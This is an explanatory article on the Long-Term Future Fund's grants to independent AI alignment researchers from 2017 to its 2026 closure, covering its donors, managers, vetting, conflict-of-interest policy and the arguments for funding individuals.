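# The Long-Term Future Fund's bet on funding independent alignment researchers

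## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and whom did it pay?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that used donations to make mostly small grants aimed at reducing the risk of global catastrophe. It ran from 2017 to 2026 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. It covered pandemics, nuclear war and forecasting, but in its last years it focused mostly on artificial intelligence. It was among the first funders in its field to make small grants to individuals. Many of them worked on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some had no employer or laboratory and were known mainly for their writing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked public forums where much early alignment research appeared.

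The fund was part of EA Funds, a group of donor funds with roots in effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The fund's name reflects longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future matter a great deal. Its managers explained many of their decisions in public payout reports on each batch of grants.

### Donors, managers and the path to payment

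The fund's income was hard to predict. Early in 2019, after applications had been open for a month, it unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. Two years later, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $675,000 through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). The fund also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which provided about 45% of its money in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

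The LTFF and Open Philanthropy also shared staff. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF from February 2021, also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations set out to separate, and *EA Funds organisational update* announced that the chairs who worked at Open Philanthropy would step down. Open Philanthropy stopped granting to the LTFF directly and for a time gave two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

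Most fund managers worked part-time, typically three to ten hours a week alongside a main job in research, policy or running an organization. This was partly deliberate, because the fund wanted the judgment of people who did the kind of work it funded. As late as 2023, EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, who later led the LTFF.

In 2019, people applied by filling in a form during a set application period. The managers voted independently, discussed the results and agreed on a list of grants. They could only recommend these to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that held the money, which then checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment in practice. By 2023, a single manager investigated most applications, the chair also reviewed them, and contested cases went to a vote. A grant had to clear a minimum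 score, the "funding bar", which the managers raised when money was short and lowered when it was not. The fund's legal home also changed. EA Funds and CEA spent some years as separate projects of another charity, Effective Ventures, until that charity began to wind down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives July 1, 2025 as the target date for the two to leave as one organization, under CEA's name.

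### From four organizations to 23 recipients

Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone at first. In March 2017 he gave all of its money, $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new nonprofit that offered researchers administrative and technical help. Beckstead wrote in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) that the nonprofit's founder had asked for $50,000 and that other donors had supplied the rest.

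His other round, in August 2018, divided about $917,000 among four better-known organizations (Beckstead 2018, *July 2018*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, received $488,994. The rest went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, to CEA itself, and to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Beckstead set the amounts roughly by number of staff. He suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time, because he thought their work was much less short of funding than before. He was already leaving the fund, and MIRI (2018), thanking its donors that summer, called him the fund's "departing administrator".

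*Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) presented the first grants chosen by a new team of five: Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka, who also led the team behind LessWrong. The round totaled $95,500, far less than Beckstead's last, and slightly more than half went to two established organizations, MIRI and the alignment nonprofit Ought. More than 50 smaller projects had applied within a very short window, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000. In EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), they sketched a future split of 40% for small projects and 60% for established organizations.

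The next round went well past that. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the April list that Habryka posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Eight months earlier Beckstead had shared out almost exactly the same sum among four organizations. Sorted by purpose, the list looks like this:

| Recipient and purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: alignment theory | 4 | $120,000 | 13% |
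| Individuals: other research | 3 | $100,000 | 11% |
| Individuals: study | 1 | $10,000 | 1% |
| Individuals: events, communities, videos, software and other projects | 12 | $443,150 | 48% |
| Organizations (CFAR, MIRI, Ought) | 3 | $250,000 | 27% |

The round turned sharply toward individuals, but only a modest part of it was for alignment theory. Four people, David Girardo, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and Alex Turner, were to get $30,000 each. Far more was for people who planned to build or organize something. Anthony Aguirre was to receive $70,000 to expand Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. Another $28,000 was for giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, to contestants at mathematics olympiads.

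CEA paid 21 of the 23 grants, or $875,150. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains why it did not pay the other two. A private donor bought the books before CEA decided on that grant. The other grant, $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. CEA also rejected a revised version because it was outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it instead. The law on paying individuals was still causing problems when the fund closed seven years later.

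### What a grant to an individual bought

Some grants were stipends that let people work full-time on their own research projects for a few months or a year, without an employer. Girardo, Kunapuli and Srinivasan received grants of this kind, as did Joe Collman, whose $35,000 grant in 2021 was his third from the fund. He studied "amplification", a family of proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. At the high end, John Wentworth received $200,000 in January 2024 for a year's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to understand the world through the same high-level concepts.

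Grants to PhD students served a different purpose, because the students already had a university and a supervisor. Turner, often grouped with the independent researchers of 2019, was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted the money so he could focus more on alignment. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov received $85,530 to be more productive during his PhD at Cambridge. Aryeh Englander received $100,000 to replace the income he gave up by going half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to do a doctorate elsewhere.

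The fund paid other people to learn. Orpheus Lummis, who received the smallest grant on the April 2019 list, planned to study machine learning before applying for a PhD. In 2021 the fund covered a software engineer, Andrei Alexandru's, fees for a master's degree at Cambridge. The sums varied widely. The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) lists $500 toward a student's laptop and $70,000 for Nathaniel Monson to spend six months studying to move into alignment research.

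In practice these categories overlapped, especially after 2022. By then many applicants came from MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers for a couple of months, and wanted to continue the work they had begun there. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for six months both to build his skills and to study how language models work internally. He had no employer for the project, but Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher in that area, supervised him. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million bought roughly ten person-years of work, divided between career changes and independent research.

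### Growth after 2020

Until 2021 the LTFF ran three rounds a year, each with around 50 applications. Bergal replaced the rounds with rolling applications, open to anyone for almost anything within the fund's remit. She thought the change gave the fund many funding opportunities that other funders never saw.

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant shrank slightly, from about $38,000 to $35,000, so the growth came from funding more people and projects. The managers also approved a larger share of applications, nearly one in three, up from one in six. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund gave out $12.16 million, over a third of all the money it ever granted.

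Funding became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the same causes, collapsed in November 2022. More people then turned to the LTFF for money. The managers raised their bar for funding, and Bergal and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

The fund's payout reports allow an estimate of the share of its money that went to individuals for alignment. The estimate counts every grant to a person, named or anonymous, for technical AI-safety research, study or retraining. It excludes research on AI policy, events, and anything paid to an organization. On that measure, individuals were to receive 14% of the money on the April 2019 list, through five of its 23 grants. In the table of grants for January to June 2022, they received about 27% ($1.2 million of $4.4 million),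 through 39 of 93 grants. In the first 100 entries of the table for May 2023 to March 2024, they received about 73% ($2.5 million of $3.4 million), through 62 grants: 44 for research, 14 for retraining and four for degrees.

The trend is clear enough, but the exact figures are uncertain. The last figure includes an anonymous grant of $275,000 for a research platform with paid contractors, which may have gone to a team; without it, the share drops to about two thirds. The tables also omit grants whose recipients did not want a public report, of which there were 13 in the later period, worth $529,819 in total. A few large grants to organizations lower the 2022 figure, including $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, and $316,000 for MATS itself. Still, by its last years the LTFF had largely become what people thought it was in 2019, a fund that paid individuals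 to do or learn alignment research.

### The closure

The fund announced its closure on August 11, 2026, and a successor launched the same day, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In the closing post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), Parikh gave several reasons and warned that the other managers might not share all of them.

One was that the LTFF was no longer alone in funding AI safety. Few funders made grants in the field in 2017, but by 2026 others ran large programs for technical research, policy and career changes, and people were discussing how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh did not think the field's greatest need was more hours of evaluation. He cared more about noticing neglected ideas and acting on them, and he doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to do that. He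 and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

His remaining reason directly concerns grants to individuals. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but a good share of those that excited Parikh most were not. He lists grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy. These took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk, and he found himself narrowing what he would consider to fit CEA's limits. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it.

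Parikh argued that EA Funds shouldn't give the LTFF's name to new staff because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), therefore started under its own name, with a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. It still accepts applications from individuals, though its own case for funding rests more on starting new organizations.

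Of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, about $0.9 million went to TAIF as seed funding. Parikh set aside the other $2.8 million or so for existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects, with the outgoing managers making the final decisions. Giving What We Can, which raises money for effective charities, also expected the managers to allocate the balance in late 2026, and still planned to pass on some donations it received before October (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

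The managers chose to spend most of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka had just started at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. Because Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the platform's founder, Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the LTFF's money. Almost all open LTFF applications moved to the platform, with the applicants' consent.

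Parikh expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, among the other funders. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has settled that round's grants. Readers can't tell from a list of winners alone what the LTFF's last dollars funded, because several funders may have backed any one project.

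## Why did the managers back individuals?

The managers never set out their case for individuals as a single argument. Most of it is there in their grant reports and their answers to donors, though, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Some people who could do useful alignment research have no institution to pay them.
2. Large funders pass over requests as small as theirs.
3. Work they have done in public lets a manager judge them.
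4. Most grants will achieve little, but a few large successes can pay for the rest.

One manager or another stated each of these premises. The conclusion also depends on two that they largely left unstated. A grant has to change what the recipient does, and large successes have to be at least as common per dollar among individuals as among organizations.

### People without a post, and funders without small grants

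In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a question session for donors in December 2020, AI researcher and fund manager Adam Gleave described a shortage of jobs in AI safety. Interest in the field had grown rapidly, but he thought most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year and still mentor new staff properly. Employers also avoid risky hires, because firing people hurts morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A grant let a risky candidate produce work that a later employer could inspect. Asya Bergal agreed with a questioner that there were too few openings for everyone, and gave this as one of her reasons for funding independent work.

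The questioner also concluded that failing to get one of these jobs was weak evidence of whether someone could have done it well. That is plausible when a job has far more good applicants than places. But Gleave saw the opposite danger with PhD students. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) that most strong candidates can find money elsewhere, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people other funders have turned down. He still backed Amon Elders with $250,000, the largest grant of that round, because he could explain why Elders lacked money. Elders was ineligible for most British funding after Brexit, and five universities had offered him a place.

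The managers also disagreed about what the money was for. Gleave saw it mostly as temporary support until organizations caught up, so a grant would have worked once the recipient no longer needed it. He doubted that many people do great work alone. Oliver Habryka thought research on the long-term future suited independent researchers, because many people needed to explore many directions and the forums let them contribute without belonging to an organization. On his view, a fund might reasonably support the same person for years.

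The managers backed individuals partly in response to a gap left by other funders. In the December 2020 session, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors disliked giving to individuals because they got no tax deduction. CEA had found a way to make such gifts deductible. He added that without Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organizations.

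The fund cited the same gap in late 2024, when it argued publicly for its own continued funding. Most major funders still had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, it said, and others took applications only at certain times or in narrow fields. There had been serious talk of closing the LTFF in January 2022 and leaving its work to others, but many of the proposed replacements never appeared. But the gap had narrowed. Open Philanthropy now made its own grants for early careers and career changes, and one reader asked why the LTFF didn't leave most of that work to it. The fund planned to make fewer grants to people just starting out because courses and MATS now trained many of them.

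In 2024, the fund also argued that researchers with another source of income can speak more freely about AI companies. The companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and someone hoping for a job at one of them may hesitate to criticize it. This is a good reason to fund people outside the companies, but it applies equally well to university labs and nonprofits. The fund admitted that its money came nowhere near balancing the companies' influence. It estimated that roughly half of a $1 million annual budget would support two to five full-time independent researchers.

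It is harder to establish whether small requests would otherwise have gone unmet. One commenter on the April 2019 list assumed that neither private donors nor large funders would have found any of the 20 grants to individuals, which totaled $673,150. Private donors eventually paid for two of the 20, perhaps because the fund had drawn attention to them. Another recipient, Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform for researchers, had already received money from two other grantmakers.

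### What a few successes can justify

Gleave told donors that the fund practiced hits-based giving, which meant backing projects that were likely to fail and declining to renew them if they did. Small grants make this easier to accept, because even a low success rate need not make the approach extravagant. Suppose, for illustration, that one $30,000 grant in 20 is a real success. Each success then costs $600,000, about the price of two grants at the bottom of Open Philanthropy's usual range.

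In April 2019 Habryka expected impact to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people, projects and causes would matter far more than the rest. This doesn't by itself favor individuals over organizations, and he raised it while wondering whether to give more to MIRI. A funder that can spot the outliers should put much more money into them, but Habryka said he had a lot of trouble spotting them. Many small grants make more sense for a funder that can't yet identify the outliers, as a way of finding them.

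### Alex Turner: good process, doubtful agenda

Habryka estimated that a manager who had only an application needed at least five extra hours, and often ten, to check a stranger who proposed something difficult. He expected the average grant made without that effort to do more harm than good. Showing good judgment in public, for instance on LessWrong, was one way an applicant could help a manager assess them. Habryka had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about in April 2019.

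Later that year he recommended $30,000 for David Manheim, who had a doctorate in public policy, although the project didn't excite him. He trusted Manheim's choice of projects and wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without Manheim's record of public discussion. Public work was not decisive for every grant, however. Alex Zhu's stated reasons for the other three alignment-theory grants of April 2019 included how much he learned from talking to the recipients.

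Alex Turner's grant is the best test of the idea, because Habryka admired Turner's way of working but had doubts about his research topic. Turner was studying impact measures, which are ways to limit an AI's side effects. His application used the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He wanted an equation for how much an AI changes its surroundings, so that a version with a limit on that change would stop at a few thousand paperclips.

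Habryka liked three things about Turner. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked early on what he should study. He had started on important parts of the problem before finishing the usual background reading. He also wrote his ideas up clearly, sought feedback early and quickly made original contributions, including work with DeepMind's safety team. But Habryka thought Turner's research direction, impact measures, was very unlikely to bring much progress on what Habryka saw as the core problems of alignment, and other researchers had told him the same. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process and not of his research direction.

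When a grantmaker doubts a researcher's agenda, good process is a better guide to the researcher's career than to a single grant. Someone who learns quickly and listens to criticism should eventually leave a bad idea, so the present topic matters less over ten years. But a grant for a few months mostly buys work on that topic. Of the traits Habryka praised, openness to feedback bears most directly on whether a researcher will change course, since a person can read textbooks diligently and write clearly and still be wrong for years.

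Besides process, Habryka relied on the enthusiasm for Turner's work among other researchers whose judgment he trusted. He thought that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not for so much. He said he spent too little time on alignment research to put great weight on his own view, so he mostly deferred to others. But the researchers he consulted disagreed with one another, so he still had to judge who was right when he deferred to the enthusiasts.

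A reasonable defense of that choice is that when a grant is small and experts are split, the chance that the optimists are right may justify the expense. Habryka made a related argument when he recommended a second $30,000 grant for Turner in September 2020. He wrote that a promising approach many people doubt is usually more valuable to pursue than one already known to be good, because other people are less likely to do the work anyway. He still had concerns about impact measures, but by then he was "substantially more open" to learning something from them.

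But the grant put more than money at risk. In 2019 Habryka had worried that, without the other researchers' support, it might draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious. Such harms affect the whole field and could be large even if the grant is small. The process argument therefore works only if a manager has some independent reason to think the agenda is at least harmless. In Turner's case, the outside endorsements provided that reason.

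### Time to look, time to learn, and a kind of tenure

Tegan McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a research group, and wanted to study questions about AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka wrote that he recommended her $30,000 to give her time to find the right job, not because of her work, though he had read a little of it and liked it. Low salaries in the field left people with few savings, so a job that didn't work out could push them into looking for quick income. He also thought it cheaper to help someone with proven skills move within the field than to bring in an outsider, who might need years to earn people's trust.

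That is a case for helping someone through a job search, with the research as a bonus. Habryka treated funding for solo research as a separate question. If McCaslin asked for more of it six months later, he would want to read much more of her work first. In 2021 Daniel Eth, a guest manager, recommended a third grant, of $80,401, based mainly on what she had produced with the first two.

Orpheus Lummis asked for $10,000 to study. His plan included working through textbooks, rebuilding well-known machine-learning algorithms from scratch and joining a safety reading group in Montreal. Habryka thought time to study was especially valuable for people on a conventional academic path, who might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable, which he believed was generally harmful. He was probably less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He had not had time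 to look closely at the positive reviews of Lummis's work, but he accepted a lighter check because the grant was small and unlikely to do much damage.

Zhu went further four months later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). He backed Stag Lynn with $23,000 for a year of building technical skills, and argued that Lynn would contribute more this way than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Zhu did not yet know what projects Lynn would pursue, so the grant was almost entirely a bet on Lynn himself.

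The decision to fund John Wentworth was much easier. By 2021 he had published many articles on the Alignment Forum, and he wanted $35,000 to build tools to test his natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, the guest manager who wrote up the grant, found the project very exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others don't find promising.

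Like the argument for Turner, tenure doesn't require the manager to believe in the next project. It rests on firmer evidence, because Wentworth had already produced research that Hubinger and two MIRI researchers valued. But in the same round, Hubinger extended the idea by backing one researcher's work partly on another's record. He supported $3,273 for David Reber to build a demonstration of a safety design by Michael Cohen and a colleague. Hubinger doubted that the design would survive in modern AI systems, but Cohen had earned that trust and would be working with Reber.

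### What an hour of research cost

Gleave put a price on the fund's grants to PhD students when he wrote up $41,869 for an anonymous student at Oxford. The student lived on about $21,000 a year and planned to spend the money on things like home office equipment, quick meals and a cleaner. Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would buy between two and eight more productive hours a week. Over a 50-week year, that works out as follows:

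| Extra hours a week | Extra hours a year | Cost per hour | Gleave's view of the price, for a typical junior safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $200 | Leaned against, but unsure |
| 4 | 200 | $100 | Weakly in favor |
| 8 | 400 | $50 | Very keen |

At one end of the range the grant is a bargain, and at the other Gleave would probably refuse it, so the decision depends on a guess about how many hours quicker meals and a cleaner would save. Gleave added that the price he would accept could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. He was also willing to pay somewhat more to help existing researchers. He preferred ten people who each produced 1.1 units of research to 11 who each produced one, because a larger field spends more time communicating.

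Full-time grants look cheap by comparison. The fund's 2024 figure of about $100,000 per person-year works out to about $50 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. The two prices aren't quite comparable, because Gleave was counting only extra, productive hours, and some independent researchers would have done part of the work anyway. He saw the same problem with grants to PhD students. He thought those already enrolled would probably stay in the field without a grant, and that even the grants that helped people begin a PhD had mostly just got them started sooner.

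Processing a grant cost money too. In April 2019 Habryka put this overhead at roughly $2,000 a grant, which was his own estimate and not CEA's. He assumed that payments and administration took up one and a half people, each of whom could have earned about $150,000 elsewhere. Adding the tax lost on a $60,000 salary brought the total to $252,000 a year, or $2,000 to $3,000 for each of somewhat fewer than 100 grants. He guessed that one additional grant would cost about half the average, or $1,000 to $2,000. He used the estimate to help justify the fund's $10,000 minimum.

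Commenters on the April 2019 list disputed both numbers. One worked out that Habryka's estimate implied 12 to 24 hours of staff time for each extra grant, which seemed too long for bank details and accounting. Another objected to counting the full salary that staff could have earned elsewhere. Counting only their CEA pay and the 10% they might have donated from a better-paid job gave $112,500 a year, less than half Habryka's total. Habryka still preferred his own approach but agreed that his original figure had been too high.

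A third commenter accepted the estimate of $2,000 in overhead per grant but argued that it didn't justify the minimum. If a $5,000 grant does $50,000 worth of good, it is worth making even after $2,000 in costs. The estimate justified a minimum of about $2,000 at most, and the higher minimum encouraged applicants to ask for more than they needed. This seems right, though the best reply was that considering overhead case by case might disadvantage applicants who were already hard to assess.

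By 2021 the managers were making grants below the minimum. The May 2021 report included grants of $2,491, $3,273, $5,280 and $6,917. By Habryka's figure, the overhead on the smallest would have been about 80% of the grant.

The managers rarely did calculations like these for a single application. One guessed in 2023 that they made an explicit estimate for 5% to 20% of grants. Another described a quicker test, which compares a proposal with a grant that is only just worth making. If the proposal costs three times as much, the manager asks whether three such grants would do more good.

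### The case for organizations

The managers also favored individuals because they were easier to assess. In a reply to Bergal's farewell post, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former manager said that new organizations with large budgets or unfamiliar plans took a lot of time to evaluate, and the managers had very little, so they were more likely to fund individuals. Habryka had already told donors in 2020 that the team was better at judging people and small projects. If the fund helped an organization grow to $1 million a year, he didn't think the managers could check its work well enough to justify paying for it.

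Ozzie Gooen, another guest manager in 2021, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to assess. A $4 million project could easily take more than 60, even if it asked the LTFF for only $20,000, and a grant of that size would give the fund little influence over it. The fund would therefore spend half an hour per $1,000 granted on the small project and more than three hours on the large one. Given its staff, the fund was right to choose small projects. The figures show that funding individuals suited a team of part-time managers, but not that it was the better use of donors' money. The former manager's proposed remedy was to hire full-time managers.

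The choice also depended on who applied. Habryka wrote in August 2019 that he mostly had to select from existing applications and could do little to get new projects started. Many of the grants he recommended fell short of what he would ideally have funded, but they passed a moderate bar and were among the few projects of a kind he thought important.

EA Funds makes a different objection in its launch post for TAIF, the LTFF's successor. It argues that the field now lacks organizations. Courses, fellowships and study grants already help people enter the field, but much less exists to help them start organizations that can hire others. The post cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable spending. Individuals can't absorb nearly that much.

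In 2020, Gleave's median guess was that the growth of organizations would overtake the supply of new people within three to seven years, and that the share of LTFF grants going to individuals would eventually fall. Instead, individuals received a larger share of the fund's money, and organizations were in short supply when the fund's successor began.

TAIF's argument still leaves room for small, open grants. New organizations usually begin with small checks, and according to EA Funds, a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. Larger funders can support an established organization only if somebody funded its start. TAIF has kept applications open because it expects to find projects nobody would have thought to request. A participant in the 2020 session had made a similar point about people, saying that the founders of the existing AI safety organizations had started without mentors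 in the field.

This reply works well for a founder testing an idea or a researcher who may later build a team. It is much weaker for someone who spends a year on theory alone and doesn't plan to hire anyone, so a grant like Wentworth's has to be justified by the research.

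## Who checked the research, and was that enough?

When a fund pays people to do research alone, someone has to judge whether the research is good. Critics complained that the LTFF gave money to people its managers already knew, did little to check what they produced, and published less about both over the years.

### Who the managers knew

Some of the evidence for favoritism came from Habryka. Nearly 100 people had applied in early 2019, and a reader of *Long-Term Future Fund*, the April list, asked why so many had been turned down. Habryka replied that he sometimes liked a plan but had no time to assess the person behind it, and that this probably explained why the grants leaned toward people the team had dealt with before. A reader objected that knowing a manager shouldn't be a key part of getting a grant.

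Habryka answered that it wasn't, since he had never dealt directly with several of his own recipients. He gave a lot of weight to public writing and to referrals from people he trusted. The economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had exchanged emails once, referred one applicant. The referral helped, but Habryka discounted it because he didn't know how freely Cowen gave them. He also said that the five managers had been chosen partly because their networks didn't overlap, and that he was the only one living full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

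So an applicant didn't have to be a manager's friend. But Habryka also said someone on the team had at least a second-degree connection to the large majority of applicants. An applicant with no mutual contacts and no record on the forums was still very hard to assess.

Habryka estimated that vetting a stranger properly would take five to ten hours. The 50 or so applications likely to survive a first look would therefore have needed 250 to 500 hours, or roughly two people working full-time for the month. He thought very few people with a record of good judgment in this field could spare the time from their full-time jobs. One commenter replied that two people for a month was a reasonable amount of time to spend distributing nearly $1 million. The cost supports the commenter. If such people could earn $150,000 a year elsewhere, as Habryka assumed, two of them for a month would cost $25,000,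 less than 3% of the round, though finding them would have been harder than covering that cost.

Habryka also argued that the LTFF looked more closely at each dollar than almost any other funder in its field. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million a year. But comparing scrutiny per dollar favors a fund that makes small grants, because three strangers who each want $30,000 take far more vetting than one familiar organization that wants $90,000.

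Four years later, Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, made the same complaint in a comment on Bergal's farewell post. She wrote that managers with little time relied heavily on their own networks, so the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and people from the LessWrong community but was much less likely to notice promising people outside those groups. She had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed. She didn't return, partly because she had come to doubt a system that moved money mostly within "existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

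Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had tried something like this and found it made more work for her. Weaker evaluators sometimes rejected grants she thought were very good or missed a serious risk. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Parikh agreed that a grant could look marginal to some managers and harmful to more experienced ones. Both replies are about how well the fund judged the applications it received, and neither shows that it was reaching good people outside its circles.

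### Disclose the tie, or leave the room?

Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, published a draft policy on conflicts of interest. It said openly that the fund expected to make a significant fraction of its grants to people and organizations the managers already had some relationship with. The draft therefore relied mainly on disclosure and seldom required a manager to give up a vote:

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Draft rule |
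|---|---|
| Close family, or a romantic partner now or within the past year | Give up the vote |
| Housemate, or a substantial romance that ended more than a year ago | Disclose, may vote |
| Close friend, or partner on a significant project | Disclose, may vote |
| Ordinary friend | No requirement |

A separate CEA policy, also still a draft, barred managers from proposing grants to their own organizations.

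Several readers thought Habryka's rules were too lax. Will Bradshaw wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and current collaborators. Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund in 2019, saw little downside to this, because the other managers could still vote and the conflicted manager could still tell them what they needed to know.

Habryka thought it wouldn't work that way. Usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a particular project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The team could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. If the expert stepped aside, he argued, the others would either take the expert's word for it or turn down a good project. A commenter called Larks took this as a reason to tighten the process, arguing that the policy achieves nothing if a conflicted manager effectively decides anyway, so other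 managers should research the application themselves.

One grant from 2021 suggests that Habryka was too pessimistic. Evan Hubinger was working with the applicant, Adam Shimi, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Gleave evaluated the application instead, and Shimi got the grant. But Gleave was an AI researcher who could understand Shimi's work, and stepping aside is much harder when nobody else on the team can follow the research.

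### Three theorists and a promised assessment

Alex Zhu's grants of April 2019 show the problem well. He recommended $30,000 each for three people doing what he called "deconfusion research", which tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety:

- Nikhil Kunapuli looked to biology. Most mutations don't destroy the ecosystem they arise in, and he wanted to learn from this how an AI system might try new behavior safely.
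- Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot represent. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, can consider positions and moves on a board but has no way of representing a plan to take over the world.
- David Girardo drew on several branches of mathematics and on neuroscience to find the basic elements of hierarchical abstractions.

Srinivasan had also co-founded a software company with Zhu and managed a team of six engineers there for two years. Zhu disclosed this in his write-up, which would probably have been enough under the 2020 draft policy. That policy called for disclosing a past business partnership, but not for giving up a vote because of it.

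How much the other managers checked is less clear. At first they scored each application from −5 to +5, and nearly every grant they favored had at least two fairly strong supporters. Some of them felt this scoring rewarded applications that everyone mildly liked. They switched to a system in which each manager could direct up to 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the choice. Zhu's three grants totaled about 10% of the money in the round, so one manager's support could have been enough for all three. The managers didn't say which grants they chose this way, but they reported that both systems produced almost the same list.

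Zhu gave the same reasons for all three. He found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Only Girardo's write-up named an outside supporter, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI. Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of each person's work.

An assessment by MIRI would have been useful, since its researchers worked on similar questions and the case for the grant relied so heavily on Zhu's own judgment. But Zhu didn't say who would assess the work, by what standard or by when. MIRI also wasn't fully independent, because it received $50,000 in the same round. An assessment after the money was spent could only inform a second grant.

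The fund did not regularly follow up on its grants. When a commenter asked about this, Habryka said the managers were too short of time. He planned to look closely at people's past work when they reapplied, as he expected many to do. He thought he would do this more carefully than a routine review, because new funding would depend on it. That approach is sensible for deciding on renewals but poor for finding out how the grants went as a whole. People whose projects failed have less reason to reapply, so the fund would have learned least about its failures. An outside evaluation in 2021 was the first to look at the early grantees together.

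CEA's review didn't fill the gap. EA Funds reported paying out $48,000 less than the managers had recommended, exactly the cost of the Harry Potter books plus Lauren Lee's grant. CEA never reached a decision on the books. It overruled the managers twice on Lee's grant, but its reasons were legal and about the fund's scope, not the quality of anyone's research.

### The trouble with working alone

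Gleave held long independent projects to a higher standard because he thought productive research was hard to do in isolation. He explained this in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, where he recommended $60,000 for Shimi to spend a year on alignment. Shimi wanted to define more precisely what it means for a system to pursue goals. Gleave liked Shimi's earlier literature review on the subject and thought that vague language often caused confusion in AI safety.

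He cited three things that made him more comfortable. Shimi had finished a PhD in 2020 and could probably make progress without much oversight. Hubinger, then at MIRI, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, which gave him some accountability and a second opinion. And Shimi wanted to join an organization eventually but was struggling to find a position during the pandemic.

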